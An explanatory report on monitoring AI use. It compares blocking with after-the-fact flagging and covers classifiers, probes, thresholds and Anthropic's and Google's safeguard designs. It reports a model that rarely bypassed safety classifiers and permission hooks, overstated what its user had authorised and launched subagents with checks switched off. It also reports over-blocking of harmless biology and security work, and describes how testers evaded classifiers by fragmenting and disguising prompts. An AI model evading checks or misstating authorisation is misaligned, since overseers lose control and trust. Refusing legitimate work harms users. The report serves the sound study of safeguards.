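# Blocking and after-the-fact flagging in the monitoring of AI use

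## What monitoring of AI use is, and where blocking and flagging part

Monitoring AI use means looking for signs of harm in what people and software do with AI systems. Companies that run large language models and sell access to them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, monitor the requests their models receive and the replies the models produce. Organisations that buy this access can also monitor how their own staff and software use it. A monitor is any automated or human system that does this work, such as a program that scores every message, an employee who reads old conversations, or a program that picks out conversations for the employee to read. Monitors act on harmful use mainly by blocking or flagging it. Blocking means checking a request or action before it completes and stopping it if it looks harmful. Flagging means marking activity for review after it has completed.

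A request for help scanning a network shows the difference. A user asks a model for a script that tries every address in a company's range and lists the ports that answer. Ports are numbered entry points through which a computer offers services. Attackers run these scans to choose targets, while administrators run them to find ports they have left open by mistake. The request is therefore dual use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

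A blocking monitor checks a request before the AI's answer reaches the user, and if the request looks harmful, the user gets an error message instead. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes one such message from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The message cited "violative cyber content" and pointed to a form for requesting an adjustment. Helton had only asked about new options for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer records a change to code.

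In a system that flags, the model writes the scanning script and the user receives it. The provider keeps a record, and minutes or weeks later a program or a person checks the record, finds the scan suspicious and marks it for review. The user notices nothing at the time, and may never learn of the review if the reviewer decides the scan was innocent.

A provider can also handle the same request differently depending on who makes it. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security professionals who verify their identity and describe their work are blocked less often. The program's tier for "red teams" covers authorised penetration tests, which are attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses. In return, most participants must let Anthropic retain records for a set time so that it can look for misuse. Approval shifts monitoring from blocking towards flagging, but Anthropic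 warns that approved users may still be blocked on permitted work.

### One question separates the designs

A blocking design holds the activity until the monitor reaches a verdict, while a flagging design lets it go ahead before the monitor has finished or started.

A check blocks if the action must wait for its verdict, regardless of how fast the check is or whether a person or a program does it. For example, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page of instructions for business customers, tells them to review each tool call that an AI agent proposes (such as running a command or changing a file) before it executes, and to hold ambiguous or high-risk calls for human approval. A program that reviews last night's conversations is flagging, even if it finishes in a few seconds. Blocking, unlike flagging, also requires someone to decide what happens when no verdict arrives. OpenAI advises customers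 to "fail closed", which means refusing the action whenever review is unavailable.

Some responses fall between letting a request through and stopping it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, for example, describes rerouting a request to an older model. Such responses count as blocking because the request is held for a decision before any model answers it.

### The older model from computer security

Network defenders distinguished blocking from flagging long before language models were on sale. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard account. NIST drafted a revision in 2012 but retired it unfinished, and has not replaced the guide. An intrusion detection system is software that automatically watches a computer system or network for signs of possible incidents.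 An intrusion prevention system has the same capabilities and can also try to stop the incident.

A sensor's position determines whether it can practically prevent attacks. An inline sensor sits in the path of the traffic, as a firewall does. Every packet of data has to pass through it, so it can drop the packets of an attack. A passive sensor receives a copy of the traffic, for instance from a tap on the cable, while the original travels on to its destination. It can raise an alert, but it typically has no reliable way to keep the traffic from arriving. NIST therefore advises deploying sensors inline if they are meant to prevent attacks, and passively otherwise.

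The two positions also fail differently under load. An overloaded passive sensor loses part of its copy of the traffic and may miss an attack, but the network keeps running normally. An overloaded inline sensor delays or drops the traffic itself, which affects everyone on the network. Similarly, in an AI service, a slow blocking monitor delays every reply, including harmless ones, while a slow flagging monitor delays only the reviewers' work.

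Blocking and flagging can use the same detection software. Administrators can usually turn an intrusion prevention system into a detection system by switching off its prevention features, and some sensors have a simulation mode that records each block they would have made. An AI provider can likewise use the same software to block requests or only to flag them. Many providers run more than one detector. Anthropic's safeguards plan for models that need stricter protection lists real-time classifiers that block and "more powerful offline classifiers" that look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The offline classifiers can presumably be more powerful because no user is waiting for them.

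The comparison fails in one respect, because an AI provider has more access than a network sensor. Network sensors cannot read encrypted traffic and have only partial information about how the computers they monitor work. An AI provider ordinarily has the request in readable form and produces the reply on its own machines. It can always place a monitor where it can block requests or replies, so a provider that chooses flagging usually does so because of delay, cost and error, not because the technology requires it.

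### Three parties who can watch

The AI provider sees the request, the reply, and the history of every account on its service. For the scan, it sees the script and any reason the user gave for wanting it. It does not see whether the company that owns the network agreed to the test, or whether the user copies the script and runs it elsewhere.

The provider sees even less when another business builds a product on the model, because all the requests then arrive under that business's account. Anthropic invites these customers to send an identifier for each end user, cryptographically hashed to conceal the person's name, so that it can trace violations more precisely. Without such identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily cut off an entire organisation over one person's suspicious activity. If the organisation supplies them, OpenAI may instead suspend only that user, after human review and warnings,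 so a mistake does less damage.

The organisation whose staff or software uses the AI knows much that the provider has to guess, such as whether the person who asked for a scan works in its security team, or whether a client has signed a contract for a test. It can log what its AI agents do on its own machines, and it can warn, slow down or suspend its own users. But it sees only its own use of the service, so it can't see a user doing the same thing through a private account.

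The provider and the organisation can also divide the work of monitoring. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system, due to roll out in phases, that stores the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic still operates the detection, but Anthropic employees do not review the records, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A customer can therefore keep its own logs and still be monitored by the provider.

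The third observer is whoever runs the system where the effects appear. For a scan, this is the owner of the scanned network. For a fraud, it may be the bank that handles the payment, and for a propaganda campaign, the social media platform on which the fake accounts post. These parties see the effect but not the conversation behind it, and often they cannot tell that an AI system was involved. NIST notes that scans and similar reconnaissance are so frequent on the internet that organisations often look for them mainly on their protected internal networks. The owner of a scanned network may well have decided to ignore such scans, despite having the most direct evidence of them.

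### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most automated monitors use a classifier, a model that scores how likely text or actions are to belong to a harmful category. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says that the company's classifiers are versions of Claude with special instructions or extra training, and that several can run at once, each looking for a different type of harm. People set a threshold, and the monitor blocks or flags anything that scores above it. With a threshold of 0.9, a scan request that scores 0.93 triggers the monitor and one that scores 0.85 passes.

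An invented example supplies the other terms. Suppose that 10,000 users ask for help with scanning and that 100 of them mean harm.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all activity that is harmful before any monitor has looked at it | 100 of 10,000, or 1% |
| Recall | Share of harmful activity that the monitor catches | 80 of the 100 harmful requests, or 80% |
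| False positive rate | Share of harmless activity that the monitor wrongly blocks or flags | 99 of the 9,900 harmless requests, or 1% |

Even with a false positive rate of only 1%, this monitor catches more harmless users (99) than harmful ones (80), because there are so many more harmless users.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the provider lowers it from 0.9 to 0.7, recall might rise to 95% and the false positive rate to 5%, which would catch 15 more harmful requests but also 396 more harmless ones. NIST found that the same tradeoff usually applies in intrusion detection, and that many organisations chose to miss fewer attacks even though their analysts then spent more time sorting out false alarms. Accepting more false positives suits flagging better than blocking, because a wrongly flagged request takes a reviewer a few minutes to check, while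 a wrongly blocked one leaves the user without an answer.

Providers publish few such rates for live traffic. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an updated version of the company's blocking classifiers came with a 0.38% increase in refusals. This is close to a false positive rate but not quite the same, as some of the additional refusals may have been correct.

### From one message to many accounts

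All these rates depend on the unit the monitor examines. The smallest unit is a single message. A message such as "List the open ports on these addresses" gives almost no evidence of intent, so a classifier that is given only this message must treat an administrator and an attacker alike.

The conversation adds the earlier messages, in which the user may have pasted a signed permission for the test or complained about a former employer who turns out to own the addresses. More context does not always help innocent users. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported complaints from security researchers that, once Claude Code had found something objectionable in a conversation, it could reject even a simple follow-up message, so they had to start the session over.

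A month of an account's activity may show scans of forty unrelated companies, each unremarkable by itself. Nobody can read every conversation on a large service, so Anthropic uses a method it calls hierarchical summarisation. Software condenses each interaction into a short summary, then analyses the summaries together for concerns about the account as a whole. Anthropic applied the method to computer use, the feature that lets Claude operate a computer. It used the summaries to identify users who might be doing harm, had people review those users, and took enforcement action if the reviewers confirmed a violation.

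The largest unit is the group of accounts. Forty accounts might each scan one small part of the same company's network. This is a split task, a harmful task divided into harmless-looking parts, which can be in one conversation or spread across many accounts. Intrusion detection has long had trouble recognising attacks that are split up in this way. NIST describes two sensors that each receive a different step of an attack. If each step is benign on its own and only the sequence is malicious, the attack may go unrecognised. To find groups of accounts that split a task, an AI provider has to compare accounts with one another and with outside information, such as industry reports on known attackers.

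Blocking can use any of these units, but only what they contain up to the time of the request, while flagging can also use what came afterwards. For example, when the first of the forty accounts asks for its scan, the other thirty-nine may not exist yet.

### Neighbouring practices

A model's own refusal is easy to confuse with blocking, since in both cases the user doesn't get what they asked for. A refusal is a reply that developers have trained the model to give to certain requests, while blocking comes from a separate monitor. OpenAI distinguished the two when it described its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from early 2026. It had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and also ran classifier-based monitors for signs of suspicious activity. A user who persuades the model not to refuse still has to get past the classifier.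 Reviewers can't follow up on a refusal unless a monitor records it.

In *Preventing AI Misuse*, a GPT-4-era overview for the research organisation GovAI, Clifford makes similar distinctions under different names. He distinguishes trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and "monitoring-based restrictions", which limit a user after a first misuse or attempt. The filters are a form of blocking, while the restrictions can follow either blocking or flagging. For example, a user whose requests a filter repeatedly stops may be flagged as high risk, then warned or banned.

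Removing published content is a separate activity, because it acts on what AI produced rather than on the use of AI. When a social media platform deletes a fake video, the AI system has already generated it. A flag at the AI provider may lead to such a removal if the provider shares what it knows.

Routine audits check whether the monitors work, rather than what particular users are doing. An auditor might draw fifty conversations at random each month without suspecting any of the users. If one conversation contains a plan for a burglary and the auditor marks it for review, the audit has produced a flag.

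### A ban seconds after the reply

Suppose the model sends the scanning script, a classifier finishes its work four seconds later, and the provider's software closes the account at once. This is flagging with a very short delay and an automatic penalty, because the reply was sent before the classifier reached a verdict. It still looks like blocking, and a provider might well advertise it as real-time enforcement, but the user has the script and can run it from a machine the provider doesn't control.

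Network defenders tried an equivalent called session sniping. When a passive sensor detects an attack, it sends forged reset packets to both ends of the connection, so that each end appears to the other to be closing it. NIST reports that these packets often arrive too late, because the sensor must analyse the traffic and detect the attack before sending them, and they must then cross the network. Session sniping fell out of wide use as more effective methods of prevention appeared.

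The answer changes if the AI system does the scanning itself. If an agent works through a network in two hundred separate actions, a ban after the first comes too late for that action but blocks the other 199. The test therefore has to apply to each request or action, not to the account. The same is true of a reply that reaches the user in pieces. OpenAI warns some customers that an error may interrupt a reply midway, in which case the block stops only the words that have not yet appeared on the user's screen.

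OpenAI's rules for its cyber-capable models combine blocking and after-the-fact flagging. For ordinary business customers, OpenAI temporarily withdraws access once suspicious activity exceeds a threshold, so the requests that led to the withdrawal may already have been answered. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI applies the same rule and also blocks individual requests. It does not say why, but a likely reason is that there are no stored conversations to search later, so monitoring has to happen as each request is handled.

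## Blocking: stopping a request or action before it completes

A blocking monitor can use only the information available at the time of the check, and how much is available depends on where the check is placed. It is usually placed on the user's prompt, on the reply as the model writes it, on an action that an AI agent proposes, or on data about to leave an organisation's network.

### The prompt and the reply

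A check on the prompt runs before the model has written anything, so it is based on the user's words and any earlier conversation. Stopping a request at this point saves the computation needed to produce an answer, but the check has to predict what that answer would contain. If a user pastes in a file of code and asks for its bugs, the same wording may lead the model to report a misspelt variable or a flaw that would let an attacker take over the server.

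Attackers exploit this gap. Anthropic describes testers who got past its prompt check by scattering a forbidden question through a long stretch of code, a word or two in each function, and telling the model to put the pieces together. Each piece looks harmless, and the whole question appears only when the model begins to answer.

A check on the reply can examine the answer itself, or as much of it as exists so far. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and most services show the tokens to the user as they appear. Waiting to check the complete reply would delay it for every user. The reply classifier that Anthropic built in 2025 therefore scored the reply at each token, estimating whether the full reply would be harmful, and the system stopped the reply once a score passed the threshold. In one round of testing, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128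 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

Some harmful replies look innocent when read alone. Testers told the model to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with harmless ones, such as food flavourings, so that only someone who had read the prompt could decode the answer. Anthropic responded with what it calls an exchange classifier, which reads each new part of the reply together with the prompt.

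Disguises of this kind also make the model's answers worse. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% without a disguise, 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets through may therefore get bad advice, but the gap between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that do less damage to the answers.

Neither check can establish who is asking, so an administrator and an intruder who want the same network scan still look alike.

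### Tool calls and outgoing data

When an AI agent proposes an action on a computer, a check can run before the action is executed, and OpenAI advises its business customers to set one up. The check receives the exact command, including the target's address. An organisation that tests networks professionally can compare that address with a list of clients who have signed a contract, and so establish whether it has permission without guessing at intent.

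The check runs without access to the rest of the plan. Reading a table of customers and compressing a file are both ordinary work, so a theft that starts with these steps becomes visible only when a later call sends the file to an outside address. A check that examines each call alone may miss it even then.

The check also works only if the agent's actions pass through it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, the small programs that decide whether an action may go ahead. It sometimes did this by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched subagents, helpers that take on part of a task, with permission checks switched off. These behaviours appeared in fewer than 0.01% of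 the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the company believes the model was only trying to finish the user's task. An organisation would still be wise to put the check in the system that executes commands, where the agent cannot change the check's settings.

The last place to block a transfer is the edge of the network. A check there can show the destination, the amount of data and, if the traffic is not encrypted, the content, but it cannot show the reason for the transfer. Anthropic uses such a check to protect its model weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run a model without any of its safeguards. Because the weights are so large, the company limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold them, and its security systems can block traffic when the volume looks unusual. Limits on volume would not stop the theft of a file of ten thousand customer passwords,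 which would fit in an email, so an organisation would have to inspect the email's content.

### Paying for a check on every message

A blocking check has to run on all traffic, so it makes every request more expensive to serve, including harmless ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that monitoring every interaction with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of the service. Smaller classifiers cost less, but Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 still added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

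That system is now mainly of historical interest, but later ones build on its method. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate example conversations for each. It then translated, rephrased and disguised the examples and trained the classifiers on them. The examples of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, trained the classifiers to let such content through.

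The test had two parts, which used different versions of the system. In the first, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. They tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get detailed answers to nearly all of ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none had obtained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. However, this prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. The second part tested improved classifiers against automated attacks concerned with chemical weapons. The model refused over 95% of the jailbreak attempts with these classifiers, compared with 14% without classifiers. The improved classifiers raised refusals on live traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

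Providers have since reduced the computing required by checking in stages. A small classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious content to a stronger classifier that uses more computing. The first classifier can raise many false alarms, because each one takes some extra computing but does not by itself lead to a refusal. OpenAI built a two-tier filter like this for biology. According to Anthropic, the first tier of OpenAI's filter checks only whether the content concerns biology, while Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts. Filtering by topic is simpler, but it sends all biology content to the second tier, including harmless material such as students' homework.

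### Probes and the 2026 successor

Screening all traffic takes a lot of compute, even with a small model. In an early two-stage version of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the successor Anthropic published in January 2026, only about 10% of traffic reached the second stage, and the first stage, which screened everything, accounted for 77% of total compute.

Anthropic then replaced the first stage with an activation probe. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers at each token, called activations, which it uses to choose the next token. A probe reuses these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

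probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Anthropic estimates that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate small model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, about 20,000 times as many.

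A probe that works during a reply is hard to train because it has to produce a score at each token, but the training examples carry only one label for the whole exchange. If two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry and only one goes on to weapons, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening. Anthropic instead gave most weight in training to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so that the probe could score the opening as harmless without penalty. The company also averaged the scores over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd word could not cause a whole exchange to be classified as harmful.

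In the final system, the probe runs on every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (0.55) and the classifier's (0.45). This combination performs better than a pair of separate classifiers, apparently because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic tested four designs by paying people to attack them. It counted a technique as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

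| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on live traffic | Computing cost (last generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate checks on prompt and reply | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last column compares the classifiers with one another, not with the cost of the model they protect.

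The cost saving is the firmest of these results. The gain in robustness is harder to judge. At the previous generation's rate, attackers would have found about four vulnerabilities in the final system, but they found one. With numbers this small, chance could explain the difference. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some tests, and the systems guarded different models. Outside the reward programme, experts found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

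The refusal rates also call for caution. Anthropic compares the final system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% figure from 2025, but it later measured the last-generation design at 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the probe was added. The final system refuses slightly more than the cascade without a probe. The 0.05% comes from a month of "shadow deployment", in which a classifier scores live traffic without acting on it. Anthropic reported all these figures itself.

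### Google's probes for Gemini

Google's work covers a harder subject and only one of the four checkpoints. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These prompts closely resemble requests from people who defend networks and, to some extent, ordinary programming questions, which are even more common.

Long prompts were a serious problem. A prompt to Gemini can run to about a million tokens, enough for several codebases, and a harmful request may occupy one line of it. A simple probe that averages over the whole prompt dilutes the effect of that line, and it missed 99% of the attacks that the researchers had placed in long prompts. The probe they selected for further study takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It missed 3%, although they had trained it only on short prompts.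 Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

Google's researchers then chose a threshold by weighting the possible errors. They counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They counted a false alarm on a harmless security question, such as how a well-known breach happened, less than half as heavily as a missed attack. They thus accepted in advance that security professionals would face more false alarms than other users.

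They compared the selected probe with a full language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that had instructions to classify the same prompts.

| Test set | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that build up over several messages, missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
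| Attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Combining two stages again gave a lower overall error than using either alone. The researchers relied on the probe alone when its score was very high or very low and passed the uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination cost roughly a fiftieth as much as the language model alone. The margins of error are wide and often overlap, so the ranking of the best methods could change with more data. Unlike in Anthropic's cascade, the probe can classify a prompt as harmful by itself.

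Google has deployed such probes in Gemini. The rates above come from test sets, some built from real traffic with personal details removed, so they do not show how many live requests Google now blocks. Kramár and colleagues also acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. A probe that misses four in ten disguised attacks will mostly stop people who do not try very hard, so the provider needs other defences against more determined attackers.

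### Responses short of refusal

When a monitor detects something suspicious, it can cut off the reply midway or reroute the request to a weaker model instead of refusing outright. Anthropic made rerouting the standard response for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. It does the same with suspected distillation, the practice of using one model's answers to train a competing model.

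The case for rerouting is that most people still get a useful answer, while the few who mean harm don't get the stronger model's abilities. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning capabilities to complete the high-risk requests. The argument applies only to harm that requires the stronger model. The older model may write a persuasive fraudulent email just as well, in which case its own safeguards have to stop the request.

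Fable 5 also launched with safeguards that silently made the model less effective on some requests, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), which drew on other news reports. Within two days, Anthropic acknowledged making the "wrong tradeoff" and replaced these safeguards with visible rerouting, which also gives developers a reason for the rerouting that their programs can read. The silent safeguards probably did not include the main cyber and biology filters, since Anthropic promised in its launch announcement to tell users whenever those triggered.

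Hiding blocks has one real advantage for the provider, because an attacker who sees a block learns which wording failed and can try another. But a user who receives a poor answer without explanation cannot tell whether a safeguard or an incompetent model caused it, and so has no reason to report a mistaken block. The provider then loses one of its few ways to learn about false positives.

Holding an action for human approval takes much longer than running any classifier, so it suits rare, serious actions, such as deleting a database, better than conversation. The approver also needs an accurate account of what the agent is about to do and on whose authority. The cases in which Claude Mythos 5.1 overstated its user's permission suggest that approvers should see the command itself, not just the agent's description of it.

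Rate limits restrict how much a person can do before someone notices, without requiring a decision about any particular request. They matter most against attackers who learn by trial and error. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a simple hacking task, and it restarted or went back a step whenever a classifier blocked it. A cap on blocked attempts would slow such an attacker considerably, but it would do little to prevent a harm that takes a single successful request.

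### Claude Fable 5's four categories

Blocking interferes with legitimate work most often in cybersecurity, where Anthropic has described its rules in unusual detail. Claude Opus 4.6 had no blocking safeguards for cyber requests. Bathgate reported in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* that Opus 4.7 introduced them in April 2026, together with the Cyber Verification Program. Fable 5 introduced stricter safeguards on 9 June.

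Anthropic trains Fable 5's cyber classifiers to distinguish four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing malware, evading security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving from one compromised machine to others | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
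| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, for example to gain control of a machine. These classifiers don't cover fraud without malware, automated captcha solving, or cheating in games, although other classifiers may cover some of these.

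Anthropic admits that defenders regularly do things in the first category, such as evading security software or copying data out of a network, when they test a system. It still prohibits these requests because it thinks they benefit attackers far more than defenders. In the second category, the same action may be lawful or criminal depending on who performs it and with whose permission. The classifier has no reliable evidence of either, so Anthropic blocks the whole category for ordinary users.

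The port scan request described at the start of this report would probably count as low-risk if the addresses are publicly accessible. If the user says it is the first step of a penetration test, it counts as high-risk. An honest professional who explains the purpose may therefore be more likely to be blocked than someone who gives no explanation.

The hardest distinction to apply was based on how difficult a flaw was to find. Anthropic wanted to allow searches for flaws that other available models could find, and to block "high-uplift" finding, meaning flaws that only Fable 5 or a top expert would find. But a request to examine code gives little sign of how well its flaws are hidden, so the monitor would have to judge how hard a flaw is to find before the model has found it. With Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic no longer attempts this for source code and allows all users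 to look for flaws in it.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some borderline requests that it knows are likely to be harmless. It calls this zone the safety margin. The margin works as a lower score threshold for triggering the classifier, so a cyber request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

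The margin is meant to catch harmful requests that the classifier scores too low and to stop weak jailbreaks. If deceptive wording makes a request look somewhat less dangerous than it is, the score may still fall within the margin, in which case the classifier blocks the request. An attacker who can lower the score only a little gains access only to borderline material.

An episode in June 2026 tested this reasoning. Researchers at Amazon found a prompting technique that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality. Anthropic then tested other models and found that less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws, and that every model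 it tried could write the same demonstration. In its view, the technique had elicited only responses that fell within the safety margin.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the flaws. By Anthropic's account, then, the classifier prevented little harm in this case and made ordinary work harder. It may still be worth having if the technique would have led to something more dangerous, which the published tests cannot rule out.

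The wider evidence on robustness is favourable but comes mostly from Anthropic. The company says that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 before its launch and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards one in a short initial period of testing. An unnamed partner sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. Single messages are an easier test than the many messages a determined attacker would send.

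OpenAI's safeguards for its cyber-capable models also use classifiers and rerouting, and differ from Fable 5's mainly in how they treat the user's account. A Fable 5 user whose request triggers a classifier gets an answer from a weaker model and can keep working. A penetration tester using OpenAI's models may see fewer interruptions at first but temporarily lose access if the activity looks suspicious enough. This comparison relies on each company's description of its own system and does not show which system blocks more legitimate work.

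### How much harmless use gets blocked

At launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards for Fable 5 triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The figure covers early use. It includes triggers on both harmful and harmless requests, so it is not a false positive rate.

Outside testers reported higher rates. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in the company's general index to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

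These numbers are compatible because they have different denominators. Suppose 4 in every 100 sessions concern biology or security and Fable 5 reroutes all of them. The average across the service would be 4%, but for a biologist it would be 100%. An average over all users is therefore a poor guide to the rate for people whose work resembles what the classifier looks for. Benchmarks could overstate that rate, since their questions may be harder or more technical than what biologists and security staff usually ask.

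Complaints give a partial account of how blocking affects users. In Anthropic's tools, examples include Helton's harmless question about git hooks and the researchers who had to restart their Claude Code sessions. After Fable 5's launch, Miller's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported worries among security experts that the safeguards would hinder them in finding flaws before attackers did. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* noted that examples of triggered cyber and biology filters were already spreading online, and called the filters "quite sensitive". Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" (Fortune, 2026). These complaints don't show how often requests were blocked, because people who got their answers had no reason to post about it. They do show that the blocks reached ordinary programming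 and defensive work, as Anthropic had said they would.

Biology is the best evidence of how much of the blocking was a choice. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company chose to launch the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. Biology-related rerouting fell by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results should now mostly reach Fable 5, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. If the 85% figure is accurate, most of the earlier blocks were of requests that Anthropic now considers safe to answer.

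Progress on cyber requests is harder to measure. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, although its safety margin is wider. Both claims can be true partly because the system card describes false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", and Anthropic intends to block whatever falls inside the margin. On a strict reading, a harmless request that the margin catches would not count as a false positive. The fall in false positives therefore does not show how often Fable 5.1 will interrupt legitimate security work. Measuring that would require the share of all harmless security requests that it blocks.

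## Flagging: finding harmful use in stored records

When a blocking monitor lets a harmful request through, the provider can discover the mistake later only if it has kept a record. Suppose a user asks Claude for a script that scans the addresses of a small logistics firm. The request looks like routine administration, so it scores below the blocking threshold and the user gets the script. The example is invented, but Anthropic has described each step the record might go through next.

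### One record, from storage to decision

Anthropic first stores the record. According to its *Covered Models*, it keeps prompts and replies for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5 and its successors, for at least 30 days by default and then deletes them automatically. It keeps them longer only for a safety investigation or if the law requires it. Storage lets a monitor reassess an earlier event in light of later ones. If the same account asks on Thursday how to use a password taken from one of the firm's computers, a monitor can connect that request with Monday's scan. A blocking check would have had to hold the scan for three days to make the same connection.

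A slower, stronger classifier can then score the record. It can read the finished reply instead of one in progress, and the provider can run it on only part of the traffic.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes these offline classifiers mainly as a way to find jailbreaks that people are already using. Anthropic can then adjust its blocking classifiers, which it says often takes one to ten days, so a flag on one user's record can help block others who try the same jailbreak. It also planned to run the offline classifiers on its bug bounty programme, which pays people to break the safeguards. Everyone in it is trying to get past the blocking classifiers, so Anthropic can check how often the offline ones flag those who succeed.

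Next, software summarizes long sessions and groups similar activity across accounts, which takes longer than a user would wait for a reply. It might find that the user has scanned eleven firms this month, or that nearly the same script was requested from four other accounts.

If the record still looks suspicious, it enters a review queue. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* explains that rules and thresholds trigger some actions and reviews automatically, while staff queue further reviews to audit the automated systems and decide edge cases. A queue lets reviewers take the most serious cases first and spend twenty minutes on one case, but a long queue delays every finding.

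Finally, a human reviewer decides whether to close the case or move on to a penalty, such as a ban. The reviewer can look for facts outside the conversation, such as whether the user works for a security company. Anthropic argues for keeping a person at this step even as automated review improves, because people confirm real misuse and rule out false positives.

### Hierarchical summarisation

A request to click a button on a website may come from someone testing software or from a click farm, which cheats advertisers by faking interest in their adverts. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues use this example in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* to show what ordinary classifiers miss. A classifier that scores each click separately gives both users a low score, and adding up many low scores does not reveal the fraud.

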